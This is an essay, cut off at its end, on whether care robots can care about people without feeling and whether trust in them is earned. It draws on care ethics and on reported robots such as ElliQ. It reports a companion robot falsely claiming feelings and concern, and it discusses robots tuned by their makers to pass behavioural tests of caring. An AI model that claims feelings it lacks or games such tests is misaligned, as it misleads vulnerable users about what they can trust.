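# Whether a robot can care and earn trust without pretending to feel

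## The question and the robots it concerns

Care robots help people who are old, ill, disabled or otherwise vulnerable, or keep them company. Some lift and carry, while others mainly talk, wag a tail or remind their owner to drink water. Many of this second group also produce words and gestures of affection, but nothing about how they work suggests that they feel anything when they do this. Philosophers and roboticists have argued for some twenty years over whether such a machine can care about anyone, and whether a person who comes to trust it is making a mistake. One answer is that the machine's inner life matters less than whether it attends to a person, puts that person's needs first and helps.

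In a hypothetical case, an 82-year-old woman lives alone with a robot. At two in the afternoon, the lunch she set out at noon is still untouched on the kitchen table. The robot asks how she is, and she says she is fine.

Suppose this robot runs on a timer. At three o'clock every day it turns its head towards her chair and says "I care about you", whether or not she has eaten, and even if the chair is empty. Suppose a different robot in the same kitchen never mentions caring, but has a camera that covers the table. When it detects that her plate has not changed in two hours, it tells her the soup has gone cold and asks whether she would like to warm it or is not hungry today. If she mentions a stomach ache, it offers to ring her daughter.

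Most people will probably feel that the second robot comes closer to caring, although only the first says it cares. A sceptic will answer that both are programs and the second just has better sensors.

The second robot is realistic. *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a wheeled robot in New Hampshire, the Stretch 4, that prompts Brian Marquis, a 59-year-old man with dementia, to eat lunch and drink water. It follows a programmed protocol that hangs on the couple's wall, and it prompts Marquis to wash only after he has gone into the bathroom. The report doesn't describe it claiming to feel anything. Ordinary meal reminders, which *AI Care Companions for Seniors* (WTOP News, 2026) lists among the usual functions of care companions, can be cruder. One that always goes off at noon is more useful than a declaration of affection, but neither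 takes account of whether the person has eaten.

A robot could also notice what is happening around it. Liu, Vu and Liu (2026), in *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities*, describe a robot that follows a person around while a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, checks for falls and abnormal postures and raises the alarm. Their experiments concern falls, but detecting an uneaten meal looks like a similar problem. Families want this kind of help. In a study that Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz (2020) review in *Assistive robots for the social management of health*, relatives looking after people with dementia asked for robots that would regulate food intake and prompt medication.

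### The robots

The simplest companion robots are the animals. Paro, a fluffy robot seal, has sensors for voice and touch and responds to stroking with apparent pleasure and affection, as Coghlan describes in *Robots and the Possibility of Humanistic Care* (2021). Its designers meant it to calm people with dementia without drugs. Robot animals are also the most common type, at least in New York, where state officials told CBS News that they had given out more than 40,000 robot pets and placed 900 talking companions (*AI, robotic companions helping senior New Yorkers feel less lonely*). One 97-year-old owner likes her battery-powered dog partly because its bark makes people outside think she has a real one.

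The talking companion in New York's homes is ElliQ, which the Israeli company Intuition Robotics makes for older people living alone. It looks like a small lamp with a swivelling head beside a touch screen, and it has no face. Unlike an ordinary smart speaker, it starts conversations. It says good morning, suggests stretches, reminds its owner about medicines and sets up video calls with relatives. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Forget Gen Z*, reports that it costs at least $40 a month after a $250 fee, and describes an 88-year-old widower who has lived with one for about four years and sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone. But the difference between ElliQ and smart speakers is shrinking. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a companion on trial in an assisted living community that runs on an Amazon Echo Dot, checks in on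 residents unprompted and draws on their hobbies and the community's activity schedule.

Humanoids such as Pepper add a head, arms and body language. *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, by Respess, Blalock and Lobaton, reports a small pilot in which 11 older adults and 9 family care partners met a Pepper trained for conversation and emotional support. Nearly all of them thought such a robot could be valuable company for lonely older people, but many worried that it would talk down to them. Global Times' *How large is China's companion robot market?* describes a Shenzhen nursing home where a humanoid leads residents in tai chi, and a small walking robot listens to a woman's story from her youth, summarises her feelings and adds a few words of comfort. Global Times is a Chinese state-run newspaper, and its article is largely about a growing market. As of June 2026, O'Brien judged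 humanoids far from useful in most private homes, and dangerous to a frail person if the robot falls over.

The Stretch 4 fits none of these types. It has wheels and a telescoping gripper, and it costs nearly $30,000. Older people in focus groups compared it to a coat hanger. The professor who runs the New Hampshire project concluded that "the look doesn't matter", whereas some designers say that a care robot needs a lovable face.

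Robots' speech has changed most since the argument began. A robot used to express sympathy through scripted words or gestures that a cue set off, whatever the person's real situation. Somewhat more elaborate systems used rules drawn from psychological theory to choose an expression for each emotion they detected. Lim and Yalçin (2026), in *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, describe the shift from those systems to large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and compose a reply to fit the context, with some loss of control. ElliQ now combines several such models with what its maker calls a "relationship orchestrator", according to Oitzman and Demaitre (2026). The review *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) also describes robots that use language models to infer what is going on and then act without waiting for a command.

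A sentence the robot composes is harder to dismiss than one it says at a set time, because it fits what the person has just said. But it can still be wrong for the situation. If the 82-year-old woman says she is fine, a language model that can't see the table can answer warmly, in different words every day, even when she hasn't eaten her soup.

A robot can also say things about itself that aren't accurate. In *To Stay in Her Home, She Let In an A.I. Robot*, Saslow (2026) followed Jan Worrell, an 85-year-old widow on the Washington coast who is probably the closest real counterpart to the woman in the example. When a firefighter first plugged in her ElliQ, it said that it was "thrilled" to meet her and had been worried about going to the wrong house, though it had been in a box with no power until a moment earlier. In the company founder's model of good conversation, by contrast, ElliQ says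 it has been "thinking about" the stomach ache that kept its owner awake that week. The ache is real and the robot has a record of it, so only the "thinking about" is doubtful.

### Two senses of care and three kinds of empathy

"Care" can mean caring about someone, so that their good matters to you and guides what you do. It can also mean caregiving, which is meeting another's needs, whatever the motive. Either can occur without the other. A son abroad may lie awake worrying about his mother but give her no care, while a nurse counting the minutes to the end of a shift may give very good care. Robots already do some caregiving, as the Marquis household shows, so the dispute is over whether they could ever care about anyone.

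Coghlan reports a similar distinction from care ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that starts from relationships of dependence. In that version, "caring about" involves conscious feelings by definition, which rules out a robot without feelings. The definition used here leaves the matter open. Coghlan also divides caregiving into functional care, such as lifting, feeding and reminding, and affective care, such as comforting and keeping company. Comforting is work too, and a robot might do it without caring about anybody.

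Dorothy Elicati, an 84-year-old widow in The Star's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024), says that ElliQ "makes me feel cared for". Most sceptics would believe her. Her remark is good evidence of how she feels, but it doesn't show whether the robot feels anything.

Empathy also needs to be divided into three kinds. Cognitive empathy is understanding what another person thinks, wants or feels, such as recognizing that someone who says "I'm fine" but has not eaten may not be fine. Affective empathy is having a feeling in response to another person's feeling, such as sadness at a friend's grief. Empathic concern is being motivated to improve the other person's situation.

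Sharkey and Sharkey (2014), in *Machines will spoon-feed us in our dotage, but can they care?*, hold that robots cannot empathise. Their claim is strongest for affective empathy. A robot that links the cold soup to the woman's answer is at least passable at cognitive empathy. Whether it could have empathic concern depends on whether motivation requires feeling, which is much the same question as whether a robot can care.

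### The sceptical argument

Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines*, made the case that later writers have mostly been answering. Robots have at best simulations of concern, they argue, so people who feel cared for by robots are deluded. The delusion harms them even if they enjoy it, because most of us want to be loved and not merely to believe that we are. Meacham and Studley, in *Care is in the Air*, who reject the argument, set out its first half as numbered premises. With a step about trust added, it runs:

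1. Caring requires feeling.
2. Robots do not feel.
3. So a robot's display of caring invites a false belief.
4. Trust won through a false belief is not earned.

The conclusion is that when a robot wins trust by displays of caring, it has not earned that trust.

Besides the two premises above it, step 3 requires that people take the display as they would take it from a human being, and some say they do not. Georgeann Krell, a 78-year-old widow whose ElliQ offers her hugs and shows hearts on its screen, told CBS News, "You have to make sure you know she's a machine." Sparrow and Sparrow can reply that delusions include unconscious reactions as well as considered beliefs, so Krell could know what ElliQ is and still be deluded if she responds to the hearts as if somebody meant them.

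The conclusion also covers only trust that the display produces. Brenda Marquis now goes out for groceries and leaves her husband with the Stretch 4. If she does so because of what the robot has reliably done, the argument does not apply to her. A sceptic might call this reliance, which is counting on something to perform without expecting goodwill from it, and keep the word "trust" for cases where we do expect goodwill.

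In their 2006 paper, Sparrow and Sparrow wrote that no existing robot could simulate emotion well enough to hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours. That claim has dated badly. Intuition Robotics now reports an average of 41 interactions a day between ElliQ and its users. This is a company figure, but it is hard to reconcile with users losing interest within hours. It leaves the philosophical argument intact and makes it more pressing, because a display that bored people within hours could not mislead them for long.

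Meacham and Studley deny premise 1. They point out that people have no direct access to one another's inner states, yet still form caring relationships. In their view, a relationship is caring because of behaviour that shows attentiveness to vulnerability, responds to it and gives reason to expect more of the same. They develop this position in a later chapter, *Could a Robot Care?* DeFalco, in *Towards a Theory of Posthuman Care*, disputes a related assumption, that good care has to be human care.

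The opponents of step 3 are more mixed. Meacham and Studley also reject it, because they think the caring relationship is real and there is nothing to be deceived about. Coghlan accepts that robots have no inner life and cannot give the deepest human care, but thinks a suitably humanlike robot might still *express* that kind of care, and that a sufferer might take comfort from what it expresses. Intuition Robotics relies on disclosure. In its code of ethics, which Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Building a companion*, the company promises that the robot will never pass itself off as human or try to deceive users about its nature. (Two of the paper's seven authors work for the company, one as its chief executive.) This promise may not be enough, because a machine can be open about being a machine and still say that it was worried.

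Premise 4 is the least disputed. It is nearly true by definition if earned trust means trust based on accurate evidence of the qualities the person is trusting in. Someone could accept it and still think it hardly matters whether trust was earned, perhaps because they are impressed by how much less lonely ElliQ's owners say they feel.

Those who would judge a robot by its conduct can therefore answer the argument in two ways. They can deny premise 1 and say that noticing the plate, putting the woman's lunch ahead of other goals and helping her with it simply is caring. Or they can accept premise 1 and build a robot that makes no display of feeling, so that step 3 does not apply. The second answer concedes more to the sceptic and may be easier to defend. Neither would satisfy every critic. Sparrow (2015) argues in *Robots in aged care* that old people need respect and recognition from their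 carers, and that robots cannot give these however honest they are.

Nearly everyone in the debate grants premise 2 for present machines, and Coghlan assumes it for the foreseeable future. Lim and Yalçin ask what it would take for the premise to fail. They note that a robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery is low, but nobody supposes that it feels bad about the battery. Lim has helped build what the chapter calls a basic "feeling" robot. Its physical states pass through an artificial counterpart of the insula, a brain region that some neuroscientists link to conscious feeling, and it learns from people's praise and prohibition. Lim and Yalçin also doubt that anyone should go much further, since a robot that could really feel sorry might also feel pain, and might act against whatever caused it, including people.

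Sparrow and Sparrow think robots are highly unlikely to have feelings, because they do not share the bodily frailties that make tears an appropriate response to someone's suffering. But they grant that if robots did come to feel love and concern, replacing human companions with them would presumably not be wrong.

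## Whether caring requires feeling

Philosophers disagreed about whether caring requires feeling long before anyone asked whether robots could care. To say that it does can mean that a person cares only while she is feeling something, or that only a creature capable of feeling can care at all. Ordinary human examples refute the first reading. Only the second would rule out robots, and it is much harder to test.

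### Caring without emotion

The best-known account of caring that leaves out feeling comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005), in the lectures *Taking Ourselves Seriously* and *Getting It Right*. He starts with someone who idly wants to flick a crumb off the table but would not mind if the desire vanished. This person wants to flick the crumb but does not care about it. For Frankfurt, to care about something is to want to keep wanting it. A person who cares sees it as a lapse if the desire fades, and tries to revive it.

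Frankfurt treats love as one kind of caring. The lover is concerned for the good of the beloved for its own sake, accepts no substitute for the beloved, and cannot start or stop loving at will. If something would help the beloved, the lover already has a reason to do it. Strong feelings usually accompany love, but Frankfurt thinks they are inessential because the heart of love is "strictly volitional", a matter of the will. Nimtz (2000) quotes him making the same point about caring in general, that feelings are a fairly reliable sign of what a person cares about but the caring does not consist in them.

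Frankfurt also writes that the lover suffers when harm comes to the beloved, which is a little awkward for this view. He may only mean that the lover's interests suffer, since he explains the remark in terms of taking on the beloved's interests as one's own. Still, it is hard to imagine loving someone and staying perfectly calm as they are ruined. In *Care and vulnerability*, May (2024) treats a sense of loss, such as grief or anger when something threatens what we care about, as one of two fundamental characteristics of caring, and then asks whether caring could happen without it.

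Even if Frankfurt is right about feeling, robots do not obviously count as caring on his account. People who care, in his sense, can step back from their desires and side with some over others. An insect dodging a hand adjusts its flight from moment to moment, and Frankfurt calls that intelligent, but he denies that the insect deliberates or reasons. A robot that connects cold soup with a stomach ache is cleverer than the insect, but making that connection does not show that it has sided with some of its desires over others. So someone could reject premise 1 on Frankfurt's grounds and still conclude that the robot does not care about the woman.

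Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* (2014) treats caring about something as wanting it for its own sake, whether or not the person reflects on the desire or endorses it. Such a desire usually moves a person to act, draws her attention to anything relevant to it, and makes her glad or upset as things go well or badly. Exhaustion or illness can block these effects while the desire remains. Arpaly and Schroeder think it is a desire because of its role in reward-based learning, in which the brain treats the thing wanted as a reward and adjusts later behaviour accordingly.

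### Caring as a pattern of emotions

In *Freedom of the Heart*, Helm argues against Frankfurt's earlier papers that wholeheartedly endorsing a desire is neither enough for caring nor necessary for it. You could want, without inner conflict, to be moved by the plight of distant famine victims and still not care about them. A father whose child has spurned him may care a great deal and wish he didn't. A housewife of the 1950s could take pride in her home without ever having asked herself whether she wanted to run one.

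Helm instead explains caring as a pattern of emotions. Someone who cares about a goal will be afraid when something threatens it, hopeful when it comes within reach, angry with people who get in the way and frustrated by repeated failure. The pattern has to include what the person would feel in situations that haven't happened, and their desires have to fit it. One missing emotion doesn't break the pattern, but Helm thinks it makes no sense to say that someone cares about a thing if they would feel nothing whatever happened to it. His view is a version of the claim that caring requires the capacity to feel, which is the claim that matters for robots.

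His main example is Martin, an executive who works long hours and provides well for his family. Martin understands intellectually that his life with his children is slipping away, but he feels no great loss. He resolves to start caring about them, which suggests that he doesn't yet, or not enough. But Martin also misses his son's school play and his daughter's soccer games, so he lacks attention as well as emotion, and either could explain why we judge that he doesn't care enough. A cleaner test would be a father who went to every match and noticed when his daughter was limping, but felt nothing. It is less obvious whether he cares.

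In *Caring and Internality*, Jaworska (2007) raises a different objection to Frankfurt. She argues that caring cannot depend on the ability to reflect on one's own motives, because young children and people with Alzheimer's disease can care about things. Like Helm, she gives emotion the central role in caring. Her objection is especially strong in a care home, where a resident who can no longer plan a morning may still plainly care about her daughter. Helm also thinks that dogs and cats care about things, although they never consider whether they should.

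The objection looks sound, so Frankfurt's side needs another way to distinguish caring from an insect's dodging. Emotion would distinguish them, and desire as Arpaly and Schroeder understand it might too, since a toddler can want something for its own sake. To choose between emotion and desire, we would need to know whether a creature with no feelings could want anything for its own sake. We can't learn this from children, dementia patients or dogs, because all of them feel.

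In *Caring* (1984), a founding work of care ethics, Nel Noddings begins with the carer's state of mind. She calls it engrossment, a receptive attention to what the other person is going through, and adds that the carer's energies shift towards the other's needs. This sounds more demanding than Helm's pattern, because it concerns what happens during the caring itself. But Noddings also recognises caring that takes effort. When sympathy does not come by itself, a person can draw on memories of caring and being cared for, and act from a sense that she must.

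### The nurse and the daughter

At five in the morning, near the end of her second night shift in a row, a nurse feels nothing about the man in bed six. She still notices that he hasn't touched his water and is breathing faster than he was at two. She sits him up, calls the doctor, and comes back after twenty minutes to check on him.

Frankfurt, Helm, Arpaly and Schroeder, and Noddings can all say that a nurse who is too tired to feel anything for her patient still cares about him. For Frankfurt, it depends on why she looks after him. If she would happily stop minding what happens to him as long as nobody noticed, she is just doing her job. If she would count that as a failing in herself, she cares about him, however numb she is. For Helm, it depends on how she responds on other days and how she would respond if the man died. If she would normally be relieved to see him recover, tonight is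 an exception to her usual pattern and she cares. Arpaly and Schroeder can say that tiredness is masking the usual effects of her desire, and Noddings can say that this is the kind of caring that takes effort.

To separate these views, we have to suppose that the nurse has never felt anything for any patient and never could. Helm would say that she is an excellent caregiver who cares about nobody. Frankfurt, Arpaly and Schroeder could still say that she cares. Many readers will side with Helm, but this nurse is so unlike anyone who works on a ward that it is hard to know how far to trust that reaction.

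The man's daughter lives a short drive away. She weeps whenever the ward telephones, but she has not visited since the spring. For Frankfurt, whether she cares depends on whether she treats her father's needs as reasons to act, not on her tears. He allows that people fail and even betray what they love, so she may love her father but be too frightened of hospitals to come. Helm requires a person's emotions and desires to mostly match. If she keeps setting out on Sundays and turning back at the car park, they match well enough for him to say that she cares. They probably don't if she never thinks of going, whatever she feels on the telephone.

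The nurse's case shows that a person can care without feeling anything at the time, and the daughter's shows that feeling is not enough. So premise 1 is false if it is about the moment of acting. Neither case settles whether something that has never felt anything could care, because the nurse has had feelings throughout her life. Someone who defends robots by appealing to tired nurses therefore needs the disputed case, that of the altered nurse.

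### Frailty and fellow feeling

Sparrow and Sparrow base their denial that robots can care as much on the body as on feeling. They argue that real concern means acting appropriately across an open-ended range of situations that no algorithm can fully specify. In their view, sometimes the only appropriate response to suffering is to acknowledge, perhaps in tears, that we share the same frailties. A robot doesn't share them, so it cannot respond appropriately in such cases.

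Sometimes only a fellow mortal will do, but it does not follow that a robot responds inappropriately the rest of the time. A robot could be useless to the woman in the kitchen at a funeral and still respond fittingly at lunch, when she does not need anyone to weep. Sparrow and Sparrow also mention an intuition that only evolved, biological beings can have real emotions or intelligence, but they concede that it may not be philosophically defensible.

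Coghlan calls the care a fellow mortal can give "humanistic care" and takes the idea largely from the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who wanted doctors to see a patient as a fellow traveller as well as a body in need of repair. The sufferer takes comfort from recognising that the carer is expressing something of their shared humanity. Robots cannot give this kind of care because they have no inner life and no mortality to share, and better engineering would not change that unless it gave them an inner life.

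Coghlan's humanlike robot would offer only a derivative kind of comfort. A jacket that squeezes its wearer can calm an anxious person by pressure alone, but the robot's embrace would comfort someone because they know what an embrace means between people. Coghlan thinks this can work even if the person doesn't believe the robot feels anything.

That last step is the weakest. Coghlan supports it by pointing out that people take comfort from a stream running over stones or wind in the leaves. But a stream doesn't comfort people by expressing sympathy, and he has just excluded comfort that doesn't depend on what the comforter expresses. A poem would be a better comparison, since its words can console a reader long after the poet has died, although the poet may have meant them.

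Coghlan's argument also proves less against robots than it may seem to. He thinks animals can arguably show empathy and give invaluable care, but cannot give humanistic care. A dog may care about its owner even if it can't be a fellow traveller in Sacks's sense. The conclusion that robots care about nobody therefore still depends on premise 1, that caring requires an inner life, and on Coghlan's assumption that robots don't have one.

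### Acting as if

In *Robots Like Me* (2018), Ipke Wachsmuth, an artificial intelligence researcher at Bielefeld University, accepts premise 1 and says that true caring involves at least conscious experience. Robots have none, so no robot is a true caregiver. But the purpose of aged care is to promote old people's well-being, and human professionals often do this while keeping an emotional distance. Patients can also only infer what a nurse feels. Wachsmuth concludes that it may be enough for robots to behave as if they care, at least where they share the work with people.

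Wachsmuth offers little argument for the premise about conscious experience, and his comparison with professionals is even weaker. He acknowledges that doctors and nurses keep their distance to protect themselves from distress. Like the exhausted nurse, they have feelings and manage them. A robot has no feelings to manage, so it resembles the altered nurse. In *Care Norms and Carebots*, Respess (2026) warns that anyone who accepts the mere appearance of emotion as a substitute for empathy may end up endorsing "sociopathic caregiving". Respess describes empathy as a felt acknowledgement of mutual vulnerability, which prompts people to notice and act. Humans may come to notice this way, but that does not show that noticing requires such a feeling. Respess also grants that an impartial machine might even help in professions such as psychotherapy, where carers can become too absorbed in a client's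 troubles.

Wachsmuth supports the conclusion with remarks from older people. One would rather have a robot help with dressing than be naked in front of a nurse. A 75-year-old might prefer a feeding robot because the person eating would control the spoon. Another says, "I would not be a burden on a robot." These are good reasons to want a robot, but not to want one that acts as if it cares. The last speaker seems to like the idea because a robot would not mind. The remarks support a machine that does the work well without expressing feelings. They are also only a few anecdotes, whereas a 2012 survey that Wachsmuth reports found that 60% of more than 26,000 Europeans wanted to ban robots from the care of children, the elderly and the disabled.

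### Care in movement

Meacham and Studley's argument against premise 1 starts from people's lack of access to one another's inner states. They extend it to animals that do not ascribe inner states to themselves. They argue that if people can have caring relations with such animals, there is no reason to rule out caring relations with a robot that can make the right movements. In their account, participants create an "environment of care" through expressive movement.

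As it stands, this moves from what we can know to what there is. A shopkeeper cannot trace the history of every banknote and accepts those that look right, but looking right does not make a banknote genuine. In the same way, people may have to judge caring by behaviour even if caring is something more than behaviour. (John Danaher's ethical behaviourism, which takes consistent behaviour as sufficient grounds for treating a robot as having moral status, stays closer to the question of what we can know.)

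Meacham and Studley reply that the meaning was never hidden inside anyone. They borrow an example from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who describes a man shouting and gesticulating at him and asks where the anger is. He answers that it is in the room, in the space between the two of them. The example is persuasive about how we perceive anger but less so about what anger is, because a colleague who wanted to intimidate a meeting could shout and gesticulate in the same way without being angry.

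They then answer three objections. One is that caring involves looking ahead to how a person will be, whereas a robot has no sense of the future. They reply that the carer's behaviour only has to give people reason to expect continued attention. This is a fair answer for anyone who already accepts their theory, though it will not persuade anyone else.

Meacham and Studley admit that the objection from responsibility is harder for them to answer. To be responsible, an agent must be open to sanction, and that seems to require some concern for its own continued existence, which perhaps only living things have. They first suggest that responsible behaviour might be enough, then concede that such behaviour without any sense of obligation may not be what most people mean by responsibility. In the end they drop the requirement, even though the care ethicist Joan Tronto counts responsibility among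 the elements of care. They say that reasonably predictable behaviour is enough for ethical purposes.

We expect a nurse to return to a patient partly because we think she owes it to him, so a nurse who walked off the ward would wrong her patients. If a robot stopped checking on a woman because the company behind it went bankrupt, her expectations would have been wrong, but the robot would not have wronged her.

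The remaining objection is that the robot deceives people. Meacham and Studley reply that the caring relation is real, but that reply depends on the rest of their theory. They also point out that human carers put on displays too, as when a nurse uses a soothing voice to calm a frightened child. They mention brain-imaging studies in which people responded more weakly to artificial emotion than to human emotion. In these studies, interacting with artificial partners also did not activate regions that some researchers link to inferring other people's mental states. In a later chapter, Meacham and Studley add that these responses may change as robots become more widespread.

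Their strongest claim is also their most modest. At the start of the paper, they say they would rather ask whether a robot can help create an environment of care than whether it could care in the way we think of ourselves as caring. A robot probably can help create such an environment, but a sceptic can agree with that and still accept premise 1, which is about whether the robot cares about anyone.

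### What a dependent person needs

Arguments like these often fail to distinguish the stronger conclusion that a robot cares in the full sense from the weaker one that it has the part of caring a dependent person most needs. Wachsmuth argues for something like the weaker conclusion and openly denies the stronger. Meacham and Studley defend a version of the weaker one but sometimes write as if they had established the stronger, for instance when they conclude that artificial agents can "care", in inverted commas.

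The weaker conclusion requires evidence about what people need, but no theory of caring. Brian Marquis has dementia, and his Stretch 4 robot prompts him to eat and drink. Being noticed and prompted is surely a large part of what he needs. A geriatric nurse told Wachsmuth that care robots do not replace human beings, but "help when no one else is there to help".

Other evidence points the other way. Coghlan cites a review of the healthcare literature in which patients and their families consistently ranked features of compassion among their greatest needs. *Improving Inclusivity in Robotics Design* describes workshops in which participants who discussed how it feels to be cared for spoke of "giving and receiving", putting others first, and being responsive and kind. They broadly agreed that only human interaction could produce this. A robot might manage some of these things, such as being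 responsive, but it is hard to see what an unfeeling robot could receive.

Coghlan also quotes a nurse who treated Ebola patients in full protective equipment and sometimes felt trapped inside the body of a robot. The patients could not see their carers' faces and felt only gloved hands, which was especially distressing for children alone in isolation. Nothing suggests that the nurses cared about these patients less than usual, so patients evidently need more than a carer's concern. They also need to perceive that concern, which they do partly through the carer's face and bare hands. This gives some support to those who emphasise expression, though in this case the concern was real and only its expression was missing.

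Sparrow and Sparrow give the example of an old woman who tells a cleaner where she wants her furniture, and the cleaner moves it. A robot could move it just as well, but in their view she experiences the decision as an exercise of her autonomy partly because another human being has given weight to her wishes. Sparrow later made this kind of recognition central to his case against robot care.

So the weaker conclusion is plausible for some needs but not for others. If the woman in the kitchen needs someone or something to notice that she isn't eating, a robot that notices and helps is enough. But it can't meet her need to matter to somebody if it cares about nobody, however well it tracks her meals. Which need is greater will differ between people, and probably between day and night for the same person.

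### Whose goals the robot has

Apart from the question of feeling, another reason to doubt that a robot cares about the person in front of it is that its goals may belong to its deployer, the company, care home or family that puts it in place and decides what it is for. If the woman's lunch matters only to her daughter and the company, the robot acts on their concern without caring about her itself.

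Caring depends on whether a goal becomes the agent's own, wherever it came from, so the fact that somebody programmed a robot does not by itself show that it cannot care. People do not choose their deepest goals from scratch either. Frankfurt thinks that we love being alive, presumably because of natural selection, and that causes outside our control can produce a perfectly free will. Helm describes a housewife who came to care about doing well in a role she had never chosen. Similarly, a nurse can care about the patients the hospital assigns her.

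Some writers think learning could achieve this. *Compassionate Care with Autonomous AI Humanoid Robots in Future Healthcare Delivery* presents Tanioka's nursing model, in which robots show an "intent to care" when they adapt their programming through what they learn about a person. But a robot can learn a great deal about how to reach a goal without the goal becoming any more its own. Frankfurt's insect adapts too. A robot that learns the woman eats better with the radio on has found a better way to reach a goal that someone else set.

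A better test is what happens when the deployer changes the robot's goal. Suppose the company sends an update overnight, and in the morning the robot promotes a more expensive subscription and no longer asks about breakfast. If a hospital gave the nurse an order like that, she might obey, but she would probably be uneasy, argue, or slip back to check on the man in bed six. In Frankfurt's terms, she is committed to wanting his good and resists losing that desire. The robot would simply pursue the new goal. A language model is a little closer to the nurse, because its training may lead it to refuse some of a deployer's instructions, but its developer can retrain it.

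Sparrow and Sparrow argue that friends and pets make demands on us that arise from their own needs, and that something entirely at our disposal is a thing and not a potential friend. They noticed that makers of robot pets were trying to combine such demands with the owner's control, with pets that sulked when neglected but that the owner could switch off. A companion that runs on a subscription complicates this, because the company has much of the control. The owner can tell the companion to be quiet, but the company can change what the companion wants from her, if it wants anything.

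Arpaly and Schroeder's account is the most favorable to machines here, since it ties desire to reward and engineers train some systems by rewarding them. On a liberal reading, such a robot might want something for its own sake, with or without feelings. But it would want whatever its training rewarded. If the company rewarded long conversations, the robot would want conversation, and the woman's uneaten lunch would matter to it mainly as a topic.

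## When behaviour is evidence of caring

A robot whose makers reward long conversations could behave for weeks just like one rewarded for keeping the woman well, with both asking about the soup. To tell them apart, an observer has to know which behaviour to look for and how strong that evidence is.

### Attending, prioritising and helping

To judge from its behaviour whether a machine cares, we can look for three things. Attending is noticing how a person is and what they need, and keeping track of it over time. Prioritising is putting that person's needs above one's other goals when they conflict. Helping is acting to meet a need and adjusting to how the person responds. We already judge human carers roughly this way. A man who talks lovingly about his mother but does none of these things won't convince people for long that he cares about her. The argument is that we should hold a machine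 to the same standard.

None of the three is enough evidence of caring on its own. A burglar watching the house attends closely to the woman, and a microwave helps by heating her cold soup, but neither cares about her. The 2025 overview *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* uses a much lower standard. It grants that robots provide care "in a behavioural sense", meaning that they perform tasks in places where care goes on, which is also true of a hoist.

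Old people seem to want more than physical help from a care robot. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), residents thought it crucial that a robot ask how they were, judge their mood and respond appropriately. Deciding what the robot should prioritise was more complicated, because a care home has many residents. One resident thought it fairer for the robot to leave a therapy session early if somebody else needed help, while a caregiver wanted it to stick to one activity. Dropping a task to help someone is therefore not always the caring thing to do, especially if the task was helping someone else.

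In *Do Emotions Matter in the Ethics of Human-Robot Interaction?*, Baumgaertner and Weiss go further and argue that behaviour matters in care, whatever drives it. They imagine Janice, who looks after Eleanor in a nursing home. If Janice is too rough, her kind feelings make up for it only to a point. But if she does the job well, Eleanor may be content without knowing what Janice feels, so good behaviour can compensate for missing emotion. Some people object that a carer's delicate touch comes from her feelings. Baumgaertner and Weiss reply that the patient needs the delicacy, wherever it comes from.

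Their own example poses some difficulty for their view, though. They allow that Eleanor may become unhappy with good care if she finds out that Janice doesn't care about her. She may be hurt, which better behaviour would not cure. She may also reasonably worry that an indifferent Janice might be less gentle next week, when the supervisor is on holiday. Even someone interested only in behaviour has a reason to ask what drives it, because the answer helps to predict behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

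### How much a behaviour tells us

How well a behaviour separates agents that care from agents that don't depends on two probabilities:

P(behaviour | cares) / P(behaviour | does not care)

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a behaviour indicates caring. It is the probability that an agent would behave this way if it cared, divided by the probability that it would do so if it didn't. The behaviour is strong evidence of caring if the ratio is high, and almost no evidence either way if it is close to 1.

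Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that the woman's robot cares about her. Here, "cares" means only that the robot's choices reliably track her welfare, whether or not it feels anything. A 20% chance equals odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The observer multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio to get new odds, then divides the new odds by one plus the new odds to get a probability. The probabilities below are invented.

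| What the robot does | Probability if it cares | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says "I care about you" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 21% |
| Drops another task to deal with the untouched lunch | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 75% |
| Does the same, after makers have tuned robots to pass this test | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 23% |

The declaration barely changes the estimate, because in this example nearly all robots make it. Dealing with the lunch raises the estimate to 75%, because multiplying the odds of 0.25 by 12 gives odds of 3 to 1. The estimate in the last row is lower because robots that don't care now deal with the lunch half the time, while caring robots are as likely to do it as before.

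An observer will rarely know whether the makers have tuned the robot like this. If she thinks it as likely as not, the probability that an uncaring robot would behave this way is midway between 0.05 and 0.50, at 0.275. Her estimate that the robot cares then falls to about 35%, which is most of the drop that certainty about the tuning would cause.

If the robot ignored the lunch, the figures in the second row would lower the estimate from 20% to about 10%. The estimate would stay above zero because even a caring robot misses 40% of such lunches in this example, perhaps when a newspaper covers the plate.

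Repeating the test helps less than one might expect, because a routine that detects full plates will succeed on Tuesday for the same reason it succeeded on Monday. Two independent successes would raise the estimate to about 97%, but two lunches are hardly independent. The observer would learn more from what the robot does when the heating fails and the woman is sitting in her coat.

The ratio also depends on the kind of agent we are judging. Bertram Malle, Kerstin Fischer and colleagues, in a chapter of Zhang and Wei's *Human–Robot Interaction* (2020), give the example of following someone's gaze. When a person does this in conversation, it is a sign that they understand what the speaker means. A robot can do it with a simple algorithm and no understanding. Gaze-following can therefore have a high ratio for people but a ratio near 1 for robots, and an observer who uses the human ratio for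 a robot will badly overrate its understanding.

This arithmetic has little bearing on whether the robot feels anything. We have no good reason to think an unfeeling robot would be less likely than a feeling one to deal with the lunch, so as evidence of feeling, even the second row has a ratio of about 1. Someone who believes caring requires feeling can accept every figure in the table and still deny that the last column is about caring.

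### What makes caring hard to fake

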